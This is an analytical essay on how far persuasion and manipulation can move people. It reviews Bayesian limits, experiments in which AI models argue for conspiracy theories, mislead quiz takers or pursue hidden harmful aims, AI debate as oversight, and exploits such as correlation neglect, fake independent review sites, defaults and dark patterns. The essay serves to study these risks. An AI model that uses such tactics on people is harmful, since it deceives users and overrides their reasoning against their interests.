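The definition used here covers both deceiving listeners and bypassing their reasoning, so all three rows count as manipulation. The last row is the hardest to separate from ordinary argument. Every argument leaves something out, and Jones and Bergen accept that there may be no sharp line between manipulation and ordinary argument when a persuader selects facts to support a case. Below, an argument counts as honest if its facts are true and the omitted facts would not have changed the listener's conclusion.

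### What limits an honest argument

An honest persuader can use only existing evidence that the listener hasn't already taken into account. Suppose there are three independent pieces of evidence about the roof. A damp reading has a likelihood ratio of 3, a sagging ridge has a ratio of 2, and dry insulation in the loft has a ratio of 1/2 because it suggests that the roof is sound.

| What the homeowner learns | Combined ratio | Homeowner moves from 30% to |
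|---|---|---|
| All three facts | 3 | 56% |
| All three, but the 30% already reflected the sagging ridge | 1.5 | 39% |
| Only the two facts that favour the roofer | 6 | 72% |

The honest roofer makes the sale in the first case and loses it in the second, where no amount of eloquence would help. In the third, he gets well past the threshold by not mentioning the insulation.

How far honest argument can move a listener therefore depends heavily on the claim. It can bring them close to certainty if the claim is true and has strong evidence they have never seen. It can do little if they have heard the claim argued for years, and usually even less if the claim is false, because most of the evidence will be against it.

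This calculation assumes that people have already worked out everything that follows from what they know, which nobody has. A roofer can persuade a homeowner without any new facts by pointing out that the stain is directly below the chimney and appears only after rain from the west. The homeowner knew both things but hadn't put them together. Finding such arguments takes effort.

### Why good arguments are hard to find

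The economist Zachary Wojtowicz asked how much effort the search takes. In the problem that Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, defines, a persuader has a list of true facts F, a claim E and a threshold p. The persuader wants to know whether there is any selection R from the list for which

P(E | R) ≥ p

Testing one selection of facts is quick, but each extra fact doubles the number of possible selections. Twenty facts give about a million selections, and forty give about a trillion.

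One fact can change what another means, so the persuader can't avoid most of this work by judging each fact separately, keeping the favourable ones and dropping the rest. Suppose a stain has ten equally likely explanations, and the roof is failing in three of them. One fact is consistent with a single failing-roof explanation and four harmless ones, so on its own it lowers the chance of a failing roof from 30% to 20%. Another is consistent with the same failing-roof explanation and three different harmless ones, so on its own it lowers the chance to 25%. Together they rule out every harmless explanation and prove that the roof is failing, but a persuader who tested them one at a time would discard both.

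Wojtowicz argues that the problem is *NP-complete*. Solutions to such problems are quick to check, but most computer scientists believe that no method can always find them quickly. In Wojtowicz's view, this is why arguments built entirely from public information can persuade people, who can follow the argument but would have struggled to find it themselves. It would also explain why law, advertising and politics employ so many people.

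Grastien (2025) points out in *Complexity Results of Persuasion* that the original proof mistakenly sets the threshold at complete certainty, where the problem is easy. True facts can only rule possibilities out, so if any selection of facts proves the claim, the whole list does too, and the persuader can simply present everything. Grastien gives a new proof for thresholds below certainty, in which each fact rules out some possibilities that count against the claim and some that count in its favour. The problem is hard because the persuader has to eliminate all the unfavourable possibilities while losing as few of the favourable ones as possible. The general result therefore seems to hold, but by a different proof.

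The result means that more computing power may not help an AI much in the worst cases. A machine that tries every selection of facts needs about a thousand times more power to handle ten more facts. But many real cases are much easier. Wojtowicz notes that if the facts are measurements and the claim is that their average is high, anyone can cherry-pick the highest ones. A person can do that about as well as a machine. An AI would have the largest advantage in intermediate cases, where facts interact enough for people to miss the best combination but a program can find it without trying them all. Nobody has measured how common such cases are.

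More computing power can help the persuader get closer to the ceiling but can't raise it, because the best selection depends on the facts and the listener. The listener in this model doesn't consider what the persuader left out, so the best selection may well be misleading. It is easy to check that the facts presented support the claim, but checking that the missing facts don't undermine it requires another search.

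### Whether truth has an advantage

If true claims have better evidence than false ones, an AI should be better at arguing people into the truth than out of it. The first large experiment on conspiracy theories, reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), was encouraging. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had believers discuss their theory with GPT-4, which argued against it. Belief fell across a wide range of theories, and the change lasted. Jones and Bergen report that the researchers partly credited the AI's knowledge of obscure versions of each theory, which few human opponents would have known how to answer.

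But that AI argued only for the accepted view, so Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested both directions on 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory. In most versions, the AI was allowed to invent evidence.

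| AI persuader | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When GPT-4o could lie, it changed people's beliefs about as much by promoting the theories as by arguing against them, with no significant difference between the two. The newer models from Anthropic, Google and xAI changed beliefs more, and neither direction was consistently more effective. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories when told to promote them, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

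People who talked with the version of GPT-4o without safeguards also rated its arguments as stronger and more informative when it argued for the conspiracy than when it argued against it. One reason may be that everyone had picked a theory they found partly believable, so an AI that argued for it was agreeing with them.

Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. False beliefs were also easy to undo. A second AI conversation that corrected the false claims straight afterwards lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. Truth's advantage was larger in what people were willing to say in public than in what they believed. Hearing the case against a theory reduced the proportion of people who said they would share a post supporting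 it by about 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that proportion by at most 9 points, whichever model people talked to. The posts were hypothetical, but the results suggest that people need more confidence to repeat a claim than to believe it.

### What happened when the AI had to be accurate

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it almost two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but barely changed how effective it was at arguing against them. Part of this difference arose because, in about 15% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't do so and often ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which lowered the average. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that true positions are more persuasive when nobody can lie.

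When the AI did argue for the theory, its effect was about 7.6 points, or 64% of the standard model's. In comparable conversations, arguing against the theories was still about 3 points more effective, but this difference was only just statistically significant, and the analysis was not preregistered.

Even the 7.6 points overstate what honest argument could achieve for these theories, since an automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories in the four experiments as false. With the instruction, only 5.9% of the AI's claims for the theories were clearly false, down from 22.8% without it. But the AI could still emphasise suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them, a practice known as *paltering*. A rule against false statements therefore removes only part of the gap between the two ceilings.

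### Applying the two-sided test

Random assignment makes this experiment close to the two-sided test. In that test, a coin toss chooses which side the persuader argues, and a Bayesian listener who knows this shows no average change in either direction. People in the experiment moved 13.6 points in one direction and 12.1 in the other, so at first sight they clearly failed the test.

The consent form warned participants that what they read might be inaccurate, but it didn't tell them that the AI's side had been chosen at random, so some may reasonably have taken the AI for a sincere adviser.

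The theories were also mostly false, although participants in the first experiment rated them at 55 on average. Good evidence about a false claim should lower belief on average, whichever side presents it. The 12.1-point fall in belief could therefore reflect sound reasoning. The 13.6-point rise is much harder to explain that way, unless people misjudged how the AI had chosen what to say. That mistake is understandable, but it gives a persuader more influence than they would have over someone who judged this correctly.

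By the same figures, hearing the GPT-4o without safeguards, which was free to lie, brought people no closer to the truth on average. If half the population heard it argue one side and half heard it argue the other, average belief would rise by about 0.8 points. Belief would fall by 0.5 points with the standard model and by 3.2 with the model told to be accurate.

Some participants were much easier to persuade than others. The gap between the effects of arguing for and against a theory was about 39 points for the most persuadable quarter of participants and 17.5 points for the least persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, while frequent AI users changed theirs less. Political views, age and religion made no reliable difference.

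### When people are paid to be right

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to a quiz, whereas nobody in the conspiracy experiments lost money by believing something false. The quiz had ten questions with two possible answers each. A persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with the quiz taker and argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, chosen at random. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

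| Who the quiz taker talked to | Correct answers when persuader argued for the truth | Correct answers when persuader argued for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| A paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was more persuasive than people whether it argued for right or wrong answers, and its lead was larger for wrong ones. Its truthful arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, less than the 15.1 points by which its deceptive arguments lowered it.

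But only about 30% of answers would have been wrong without persuasion, so truthful persuaders had far fewer answers to change. Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong (12.2/29.8) and misled people on about 22% of those that would have been right (15.1/70.2). Human persuaders corrected 26% and misled people on 11%. By this measure, truth was about twice as persuasive as falsehood. Some of the difference is probably due to the listeners, because people who get a question wrong are often guessing, while many who get it right know the answer. When Liu and colleagues dropped twelve questions that nearly everyone could answer alone, truthful persuasion also had the larger effect in percentage points, 15.3 compared with 10.9.

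If truthful and deceptive arguments were equally common, advice would not raise quiz takers' average score. They would score 70.2% with a human persuader, 68.8% with Claude and 70.2% alone.

Quiz takers became warier of Claude's wrong answers. Its success in arguing for them fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success with right answers didn't fall significantly. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. There was no such drop for human persuaders. Listeners may therefore develop some protection against an AI that keeps misleading them on subjects they know, but they need to catch it first. An AI that lied only about subjects its listeners didn't know would give them fewer chances to catch it.

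Truthful arguments did less well in a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, which beat the human persuaders from the first experiment only when it argued for wrong answers. Its truthful arguments raised accuracy by 8.3 points, while its deceptive ones lowered accuracy by 17.5.

Liu and colleagues also looked for what made Claude persuasive. It wrote about 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for people, and it used more words that express total conviction, such as "completely". Those words predicted success even after controlling for length. The analysis can't show that they caused the success, but a confident tone isn't evidence about a trivia answer, so any influence it had didn't come from honest argument.

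### Letting both sides argue

In all these experiments, each listener heard one side. Several AI researchers hope that truth does better in a debate, where two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides. They reason that a skilled opponent can expose a false case more easily than its advocate can defend it. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is right half of the time.

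In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage was large for people with mainstream views, but among sceptics it was too small to rule out chance.

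In sessions with a single adviser, advisers who were right changed judges' minds at a higher rate, but advisers who were wrong did so in nine more sessions because more judges began with the right answer. When the adviser was right and the judge began with the wrong answer, the judge switched in 62 of 83 sessions (75%). When the adviser was wrong and the judge began with the right answer, the judge switched in 71 of 140 sessions (51%).

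*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects, such as mirror life, and a more capable debater, Claude Opus 4.5. It reports several experiments with 507 people in total. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser produced no improvement. The gain is large, but the questions had two possible answers, so 57.6% is not much better than guessing. Accuracy started low partly by design, because about half of the judges began with a false belief about the subject. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

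Debate had mixed effects when the judges were AI models. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also found that when panels of similar judges discussed the question, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer adopted the right one. In more varied panels, the pattern reversed.

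Earlier debate experiments had mixed results too. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. So if a homeowner has two AI advisers and neither has inspected the roof, they can expose flaws in each other's reasoning but can't supply the missing evidence.

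Debate may also protect listeners less as persuaders improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes experiments by Engels and colleagues that compared several ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but the success rates of all the methods fell as the gap grew.

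## How far cognitive biases can be exploited

A manipulator can persuade a listener who reasons badly of more than the evidence supports. How much more depends on the mistake in reasoning, and only some mistakes leave a limit on what the listener will believe.

### New stories about old facts

A roofer can change what a homeowner believes about a roof by explaining a brown stain the homeowner has seen for years. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) worked out how far such an explanation can change a belief. They assume that the listener compares the explanations offered, adopts the one that makes the known facts most likely, and then updates correctly.

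Suppose the homeowner thinks that failing and sound roofs each have a 40% chance of leaving such a stain. The stain is then no evidence either way, and the homeowner's estimate of the chance that the roof is failing stays at 30%. If the roofer claims that every failing roof leaves a stain and no sound roof does, the chance of a stain is only 30%, because 30% of roofs are failing, so the homeowner's own explanation fits better. If the roofer instead claims that every failing roof leaves a stain and so does one sound roof in seven, the chance of a stain is 30% + 70% × 1/7, or 40%. This fits as well as the homeowner's explanation, and a homeowner who accepts it raises the estimate to 30/40, or 75%.

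No story can take this homeowner any higher. Let p be the prior and F the probability that the listener's own explanation gave to the facts. A new story must give them a probability of at least F, and P(facts, if the claim is true) can't be more than 1, so:

posterior = p × P(facts, if the claim is true) / P(facts) ≤ p / F

| How likely the homeowner's own explanation made the facts | Highest belief a new story can produce |
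|---|---|
| 90% | 33% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 40% | 75% |
| 30% or less | 100% |

This limit resembles the p/t limit for a Bayesian listener but is much weaker, because it restricts only how far each belief can move, not how often the listener acts. The roofer can tell a second story to homeowners with clean ceilings, an outcome they had thought 60% likely. In this story, water from a failing roof always runs down inside the walls. If three in seven sound roofs also leave the ceiling clean, the story fits as well as the homeowner's own and raises the belief that the roof is failing to 50%, which is just enough to act. The roofer can therefore sell to all 100 homeowners, whereas at most 60 would buy if they reasoned correctly. The homeowners' mistake is that they don't ask what the roofer would have told them if the ceiling had looked different.

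Complicated facts give a persuader even more freedom. In an example from Schwartzstein and Sunderam, an investor is evaluating an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and next three succeeded. If the chance of success has been the same all along, the investor should estimate a 57% chance that the sixth company will succeed. The entrepreneur's promoter says that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, and the estimate rises to 80%. The promoter's story is false in this example, but it fits the record better than the true explanation does. The record would have a probability of 8.3% under the false story and 1.7% under the true one. An investor open to any story could end up at 99%. A longer record could make the investor easier to mislead, because it would contain more points at which something might have changed. Only data with a single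 possible interpretation reliably protects the investor.

A rival persuader can protect the listener by explaining the evidence away. Suppose a neighbour says that every house in the street has a stain like the homeowner's. This story gives the stain a probability of 100%, so no other story can fit it better, and the homeowner's estimate stays at 30%. Competing storytellers therefore tend to lead listeners to disregard the data, whereas competing investigators reveal more of the truth. The neighbour's story protects the homeowner from a dishonest roofer, but it also hides the warning if the stain is a bad sign.

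Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners can't think of new stories themselves and don't discount a story because a biased person tells it. They report that their main results hold when listeners are more sceptical of biased persuaders. Their most important assumption for the upper bound on persuasion is that the persuader can't change listeners' prior beliefs without pointing to some data. Without this assumption, a listener open to any story could end up believing anything. Their model also supports the view that private, tailored messages persuade better than a single public one.

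### Counting the same evidence twice

Another mistake, treating related sources as independent, removes almost any limit on persuasion. Someone who hears a claim from five websites may count it as five pieces of evidence, even though all five sites copied the same press release. In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (2022), Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin show that a persuader with enough messages can lead such a listener to almost any belief.

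Suppose the roofer has one weak fact with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. It should move the homeowner from 30% to 34%, and hearing it again should change nothing. A homeowner who treats each repetition as new evidence multiplies the odds by 1.2 every time:

| Times heard | Correct belief | Belief if each repetition counts as new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% |
| 5 | 34% | 52% |
| 10 | 34% | 73% |
| 21 | 34% | 95% |

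Weak evidence is also easy to find, which makes the mistake more dangerous. Suppose every failing roof shows some small sign of wear, and so do five in six sound roofs. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, and about 88% of homeowners have a roof with the sign. By mentioning it five times, the roofer can sell to all 88%, well above the 60% limit for correct reasoners. With a sign so common that its ratio is only 1.01, the roofer would need to mention it 86 times but could sell to more than 99% of homeowners.

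A persuader who controls several sources can go further and make people believe the opposite of the truth. Levy and colleagues give an example with ten sources, each right 60% of the time. These could be review websites secretly owned by one company, read by a customer who starts out thinking a roofer is equally likely to be good or bad. When the roofer is bad, all ten sites say so a third of the time. The rest of the time, four say so and six call the roofer good. Each site is still right 60% of the time (1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 40%), so checking the accuracy of any one site reveals nothing wrong. But a customer who thinks the sites are independent and sees six favourable reviews out of ten becomes about 69% sure that the roofer is good. The company reverses the reviews when the roofer is good. It therefore misleads the customer two thirds of the time, and with enough sites it could do so almost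 always.

Levy and colleagues call this a worst case because the listener never suspects any connection between the sources, and the persuader has full commitment and can send any number of messages. Several experiments they cite find that people neglect such connections, but a few repetitions in a laboratory differ greatly from 86 on a doorstep.

In real conversations, people's beliefs don't seem to shift steadily with each message. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), Moore, Goodman and colleagues had GPT-5 argue against people's views and asked for their opinion after every message. Listeners fell into two groups. One group of 44 ended up only about 4 points closer to the AI's side on a 100-point scale. The other 40 ended up about 44 points closer, but most of the movement came early, and some of it then reversed. If each of four messages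 instead tripled a listener's odds, a belief that started at 30% would rise to 56%, 79%, 92% and 97%.

The conversations were short and the AI could make new arguments each time, so the experiment doesn't test pure repetition, but it does suggest that extra messages soon stop helping. Appeals to authority, which should work well on people who trust experts too readily, were associated with smaller shifts in opinion, both in this experiment and in a larger set of debates that Moore and colleagues re-analysed.

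### Nudges, and why defaults are different

Governments and companies have tried to use people's biases for years, mostly through *nudges*, which change how a choice is presented but not the options or their prices. Examples include a reminder or a letter saying that most neighbours have already paid their tax. Nudges are a useful test of how far biases can be exploited because they rely on psychology rather than new evidence.

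Nudges may have a much smaller average effect than published studies suggest. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If 30% of homeowners would have booked a roof inspection anyway, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 46%. But journals prefer striking results, and when Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for this bias, the average fell to about 0.04 standard deviations, which would raise the share to only 31%. The correction depends on a statistical model of which studies go unpublished, and some nudges may still work even if the average effect is near zero.

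In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided much of the bias from selective publication by obtaining the full records of two American "nudge units", which run trials for government agencies. Nudges in academic papers raised the share of people doing what the designers wanted by 8.7 percentage points on average. In the government trials, which covered millions of people, the average was 1.4 points. The nudges in the two sets differed somewhat, but DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to selective publication of small studies.

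Selective publication can produce such a gap. Suppose a nudge's true effect is 1.4 points, and many small teams test it with a standard error of 4 points. A result is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 7.8 points. If journals publish only those results, then even if nobody makes a mistake or lies, the published average will be about 9.5 points.

Defaults are the main exception to these small effects. A default is what happens if a person does nothing, so it can affect people without getting them to act. Suppose that, of 100 homeowners, 20 want a yearly inspection enough to sign up for it, 20 dislike the idea enough to cancel it, and 60 won't bother to do either. Then 20 get the inspection if homeowners have to opt in, and 80 get it if they have to opt out. Changing the default raises the inspection rate by 60 percentage points without changing anyone's opinion of inspections.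 Some people may also take the default as a recommendation, or see giving it up as a loss.

The power to set a default belongs to whoever writes the form, even if that person argues badly. An AI assistant has this power if it books appointments and renews contracts unless its user objects, but a chatbot that can only talk does not. Defaults also have little effect on people with strong preferences. The 20 homeowners who dislike inspections cancel them, and nearly everyone would cancel if the default were a new roof at full price.

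### Dark patterns

A *dark pattern* is a design that steers people into choices they would otherwise reject, for example by hiding the button that cancels a subscription. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) tested such designs by offering Americans a data-protection plan. With a neutral screen, about 11% accepted. A mild dark pattern, which made accepting easier than refusing, raised this to 26%. An aggressive one, which made anyone who refused go through several more screens and delays, raised it to 42%. The persuasion rate, meaning the share of people who accepted among those who would otherwise have refused, was about 17% for the mild version and 35% for the aggressive one.

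These effects are much larger than those of typical nudges, and the difference between the mild and aggressive versions shows that designers can gain by adding obstacles. But some people probably accepted only to get past the screens. Obstacles make refusing take longer, so they work partly by penalizing refusal and only partly by persuasion. The method also works best when the decision seems minor. Few people would make a major purchase to escape a tedious website, and in a chat they can close the window.

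### AI told to manipulate

Recent experiments test manipulation more directly by giving a chatbot a hidden aim and measuring its effect on the people who talk to it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people consult GPT-4o about hypothetical purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or personal problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The study used three versions of the chatbot. The neutral version tried to help, the second earned points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, and the third had the same aim as the second plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

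| Chatbot | Moved to a harmful option (purchases) | Moved to a harmful option (personal problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral chatbot on purchases, which would make the effect somewhat smaller.)

Giving the chatbot a hidden aim made a large difference, but the list of tactics had no clear additional effect. The list may have made the hidden aim easier to notice. In purchase decisions, 29% of people who used the chatbot with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those who used the one without it. Most people still called both manipulative chatbots helpful.

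Sabour and colleagues conclude that manipulation needs no sophisticated technique, but they instructed their second chatbot to reason about the person's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses before each reply, and gave it the person's personality scores. GPT-4o may also have learned the listed tactics in training. The choices probably contributed to the large shifts too, since the products were unbranded, the problems were someone else's, and participants lost nothing by deciding badly.

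Google DeepMind ran a much larger test on Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on public policy, investment and health supplements with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked to a model with the same goal but instructions not to deceive or invent facts. A third group read cards that argued for one side.

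In the policy conversations, the model used tactics such as guilt, fear or false urgency in 30.3% of its replies when it was told to, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Both versions changed policy opinions and won petition signatures more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between them, and neither significantly increased donations. On investment, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing views or getting people to stake their own bonus. Its advantage was clearer on health, where it reversed more people's preferences than the other version or the cards did, but neither version got more people to give up money for the supplement.

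Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, since conversations that included them were less likely to change people's minds. Conversations that disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people's surroundings were more likely to. Akbulut and colleagues didn't assign individual tactics at random, so the model may have turned to guilt when it was already failing to persuade someone. The cards were also one-sided, so the experiment measures what conversation adds to the effect of reading biased material, rather than the total effect of manipulation.

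A third experiment shows that the presence of a tactic is weak evidence that it works. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. Some of the chatbots had a hidden incentive, either harmful or benign. The researchers scored the conversations using existing methods for detecting manipulation. Nearly all the scores had correlations of less than 0.05 in size with how far people's beliefs moved. The exception was a general rating of how persuasive the AI was, at 0.14. A safety test that counts manipulative phrases could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much a chatbot changes people's minds.

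### Whether small averages limit an adaptive persuader

A persuader that could choose among many techniques, combine them and learn from the results might have a much larger effect than any one technique has on average. If a technique wins over 10 people in 100 but puts off another 8, a persuader who knew not to use it on those 8 could gain 10 percentage points instead of 2.

People do seem to vary this much. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the median change in belief was close to zero, but the standard deviation was about 22 points. Some of that spread is noise in how people use the scale, and some comes from chatbots pushing in different directions. The two groups that Moore and colleagues found also suggest that an average can hide a large effect on half the listeners.

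To exploit these differences, the persuader has to predict them. Shen and colleagues gave language models the conversations and each person's starting belief, and asked them to predict how far the belief had moved. The best predictions, from GPT-4o, correlated at 0.46 with the real changes, and so explained about a fifth of the variation. Starting beliefs probably account for part of this correlation, since someone at 95 out of 100 can't rise much. Adding people's personality scores and backgrounds didn't consistently improve the predictions. Choosing the right message beforehand is harder than reading a finished conversation, so present models seem able to get only a small part of the possible gain from tailoring.

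Combining techniques also has a mixed record. Ten nudges that each added 1.4 points would add 14 if their effects summed. Extra obstacles made the aggressive dark patterns more effective, but extra tactics helped the chatbots little. Techniques that work in the same way, such as by creating a sense of urgency, probably sway many of the same people, and a listener who notices one may start to distrust the rest.

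An AI system's clearest advantage over people is in testing persuasion techniques. To reliably detect a gain of 1.4 points on a base of 30%, an experimenter needs about 17,000 people in each of two groups. Few psychologists can afford that, but a company whose chatbot holds a million conversations a day could run 29 such tests daily. The gain from testing depends on how much the techniques differ. If their true effects average 1.4 points with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 100 will add only about 3.9 points, but with a standard deviation of 5 points, it will add about 14.

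The company would have to run its tests on real people. Moore and colleagues found that a crude persuader swayed language models playing listeners too easily, so a system that practised on them could learn tricks that fail on humans. A simulated listener with explicit, linked beliefs behaved more realistically, which may eventually make practice cheaper. Tests on real people are slower and can attract attention, and listeners may grow wary of a trick after many of them have seen it.

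The small averages are therefore good evidence that no simple trick works on nearly everyone, but they don't put an upper limit on what a persuader that learns from its results could do. The chatbots in these experiments followed written instructions for a single conversation, and nobody had trained them on which messages succeeded. An adaptive system could plausibly double or triple the effect of an ordinary nudge and still leave most people unmoved. It could do far more if it also controlled the defaults, or several sources that the listener believed were independent.

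## Tests from brainwashing, hypnosis and mind-control programmes

In the 1950s, Chinese captors spent months or years trying to change prisoners' politics, and the CIA began a long search for ways to control human behaviour. Both had means that no chatbot has. If there were an easy way to make most people believe or do anything, one of these efforts should have had a good chance of finding it.

### Prisoners of war in Korea

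The word *brainwashing* comes from the Chinese phrase *hsi nao*. Many people in the West took it to mean an irresistible scientific weapon developed from Ivan Pavlov's work on conditioning. In *Brainwashing* (1960), the psychologist Edgar Schein doubted the link with Pavlov and preferred the term "coercive persuasion". He thought the methods were well known and that people could resist them.

The Chinese captured most of the American prisoners in the winter of 1950–51. Hunger, cold and untreated illness killed more than 40% of them within six months. Conditions then improved, but the Chinese set out to break the prisoners' loyalty to one another. They separated officers from their men, banned religious services, planted informers and withheld letters from home unless the news was bad or trivial. Prisoners who cooperated got fruit, cigarettes and more freedom to move around, while those who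 kept resisting got hard labour. Everyone had to attend daily political lectures and discuss them afterwards.

Estimates of how many American prisoners collaborated range from 10% to 70%, depending on what counts as collaboration. In *Brainwashing in Korea*, a 1957 newspaper report, an Air Force surgeon claims that about 70% of captured American soldiers became traitors. But according to Schein, the prisoners collaborated mostly to survive, and they often didn't realise how the Chinese would use what they had said or signed.

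Schein found that "virtually none" of the prisoners converted to communism. At the end of the war, 21 Americans refused to go home, compared with about 4,400 who returned, or roughly one in 200. Some of the 21 had other reasons to stay, such as fear of punishment for informing on fellow prisoners, so this figure may overstate the number of converts.

Collaboration was so much more common than conversion because food and threats can change what people do without changing what they believe. A hungry prisoner may sign a peace petition for an extra meal and think no better of communism. The captors obtained this kind of collaboration through rewards and force rather than persuasion. Schein, Schneier and Barker conclude in *Coercive Persuasion* (1961) that the indoctrination was "not very effective" but that the social control was effective.

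Some of the captors' methods did rely on words. According to the policy blog Global Dashboard, Chinese captors first got a prisoner to admit that America had faults, then to write and sign a list of those faults, and finally to share the list in a discussion group or a radio broadcast. Each step seemed trivial to the prisoner, but the captors could use the result as propaganda.

The camps were a poor test of how well argument could convert people. The Chinese army largely stopped trying to convert American prisoners after the middle of 1951. Its lecturers also made obvious mistakes, such as telling the prisoners that very few of them owned a car.

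### Thought reform in Chinese prisons

The Chinese also arrested several hundred Western missionaries, businessmen and professionals on the mainland. Schein roughly estimated that no more than 50 of them went through the full programme of "thought reform", which was much more intense than anything in the Korean camps.

A new prisoner joined a cell of Chinese prisoners who had already begun their own reform. They couldn't advance as a group until he confessed. They humiliated him, and sometimes beat him, day and night for weeks or months. Guards might chain his hands behind his back, so he needed his cellmates' help to eat. Nobody told him what his crime was. He had to find it by going over his life from what the Communists called "the people's standpoint".

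Schein divides the process into two phases. The first, "unfreezing", wore down the prisoner's strength, relationships and self-respect. In the second, "changing", he began to identify with a cellmate and see himself as the cellmate did. He might decide that an innocent letter home about a trip through farmland had given economic information to the enemy. Once his confession seemed sincere, the others became friendly and his isolation ended.

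Even so, few prisoners went on defending communism and admitting their crimes after their release. *Coercive Persuasion* draws partly on interviews with supposedly brainwashed Americans three to five years later. By then, some of those who had left China with Communist views wondered how they could have believed them. Others were still undecided, and several had changed for good and still thought they had been guilty.

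In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, first published in 1961, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1989) groups released prisoners into the obviously confused, "apparent converts" and "apparent resisters". The word "apparent" matters because what a prisoner said at the border was poor evidence of what he would believe later. The clearest lasting convert in the book is a Jesuit whom Lifton calls Father Simon.

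Schein doesn't say exactly how many prisoners changed permanently. If it was five of the 50, thought reform had a lasting effect on 10% of them, about twenty times the share of American prisoners of war who refused to go home. He thought it worked only on people who were predisposed to change. Some had come to China unsure of their values. Prisoners who had seen only the Communists' orderly takeover of cities such as Peking were more receptive than those who had seen the violence of land reform.

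To apply these results to AI, we need to separate what the captors said from what they could do to a prisoner's body and surroundings:

| What the captors did | What a persuader with only words could do |
|---|---|
| Withheld food and sleep, and used chains and beatings | Nothing comparable |
| Cut off letters and broke up friendships | Encourage the listener to withdraw from other people |
| Surrounded the prisoner with people who all agreed | Supply many voices that agree, which the listener can switch off |
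| Threatened death or endless imprisonment | Make threats, which work only if the listener believes them |
| Asked for small admissions and then larger ones | The same |
| Retold the prisoner's past as a series of crimes | The same |

A chatbot could copy the last two methods directly. The last is an extreme case of persuading someone by reinterpreting facts they already know. But in the prisons, verbal persuasion depended on the captors' control over the prisoners. Schein found that lectures, study sessions and written autobiographies had little effect on Western prisoners until months of pressure had made them start to re-evaluate themselves.

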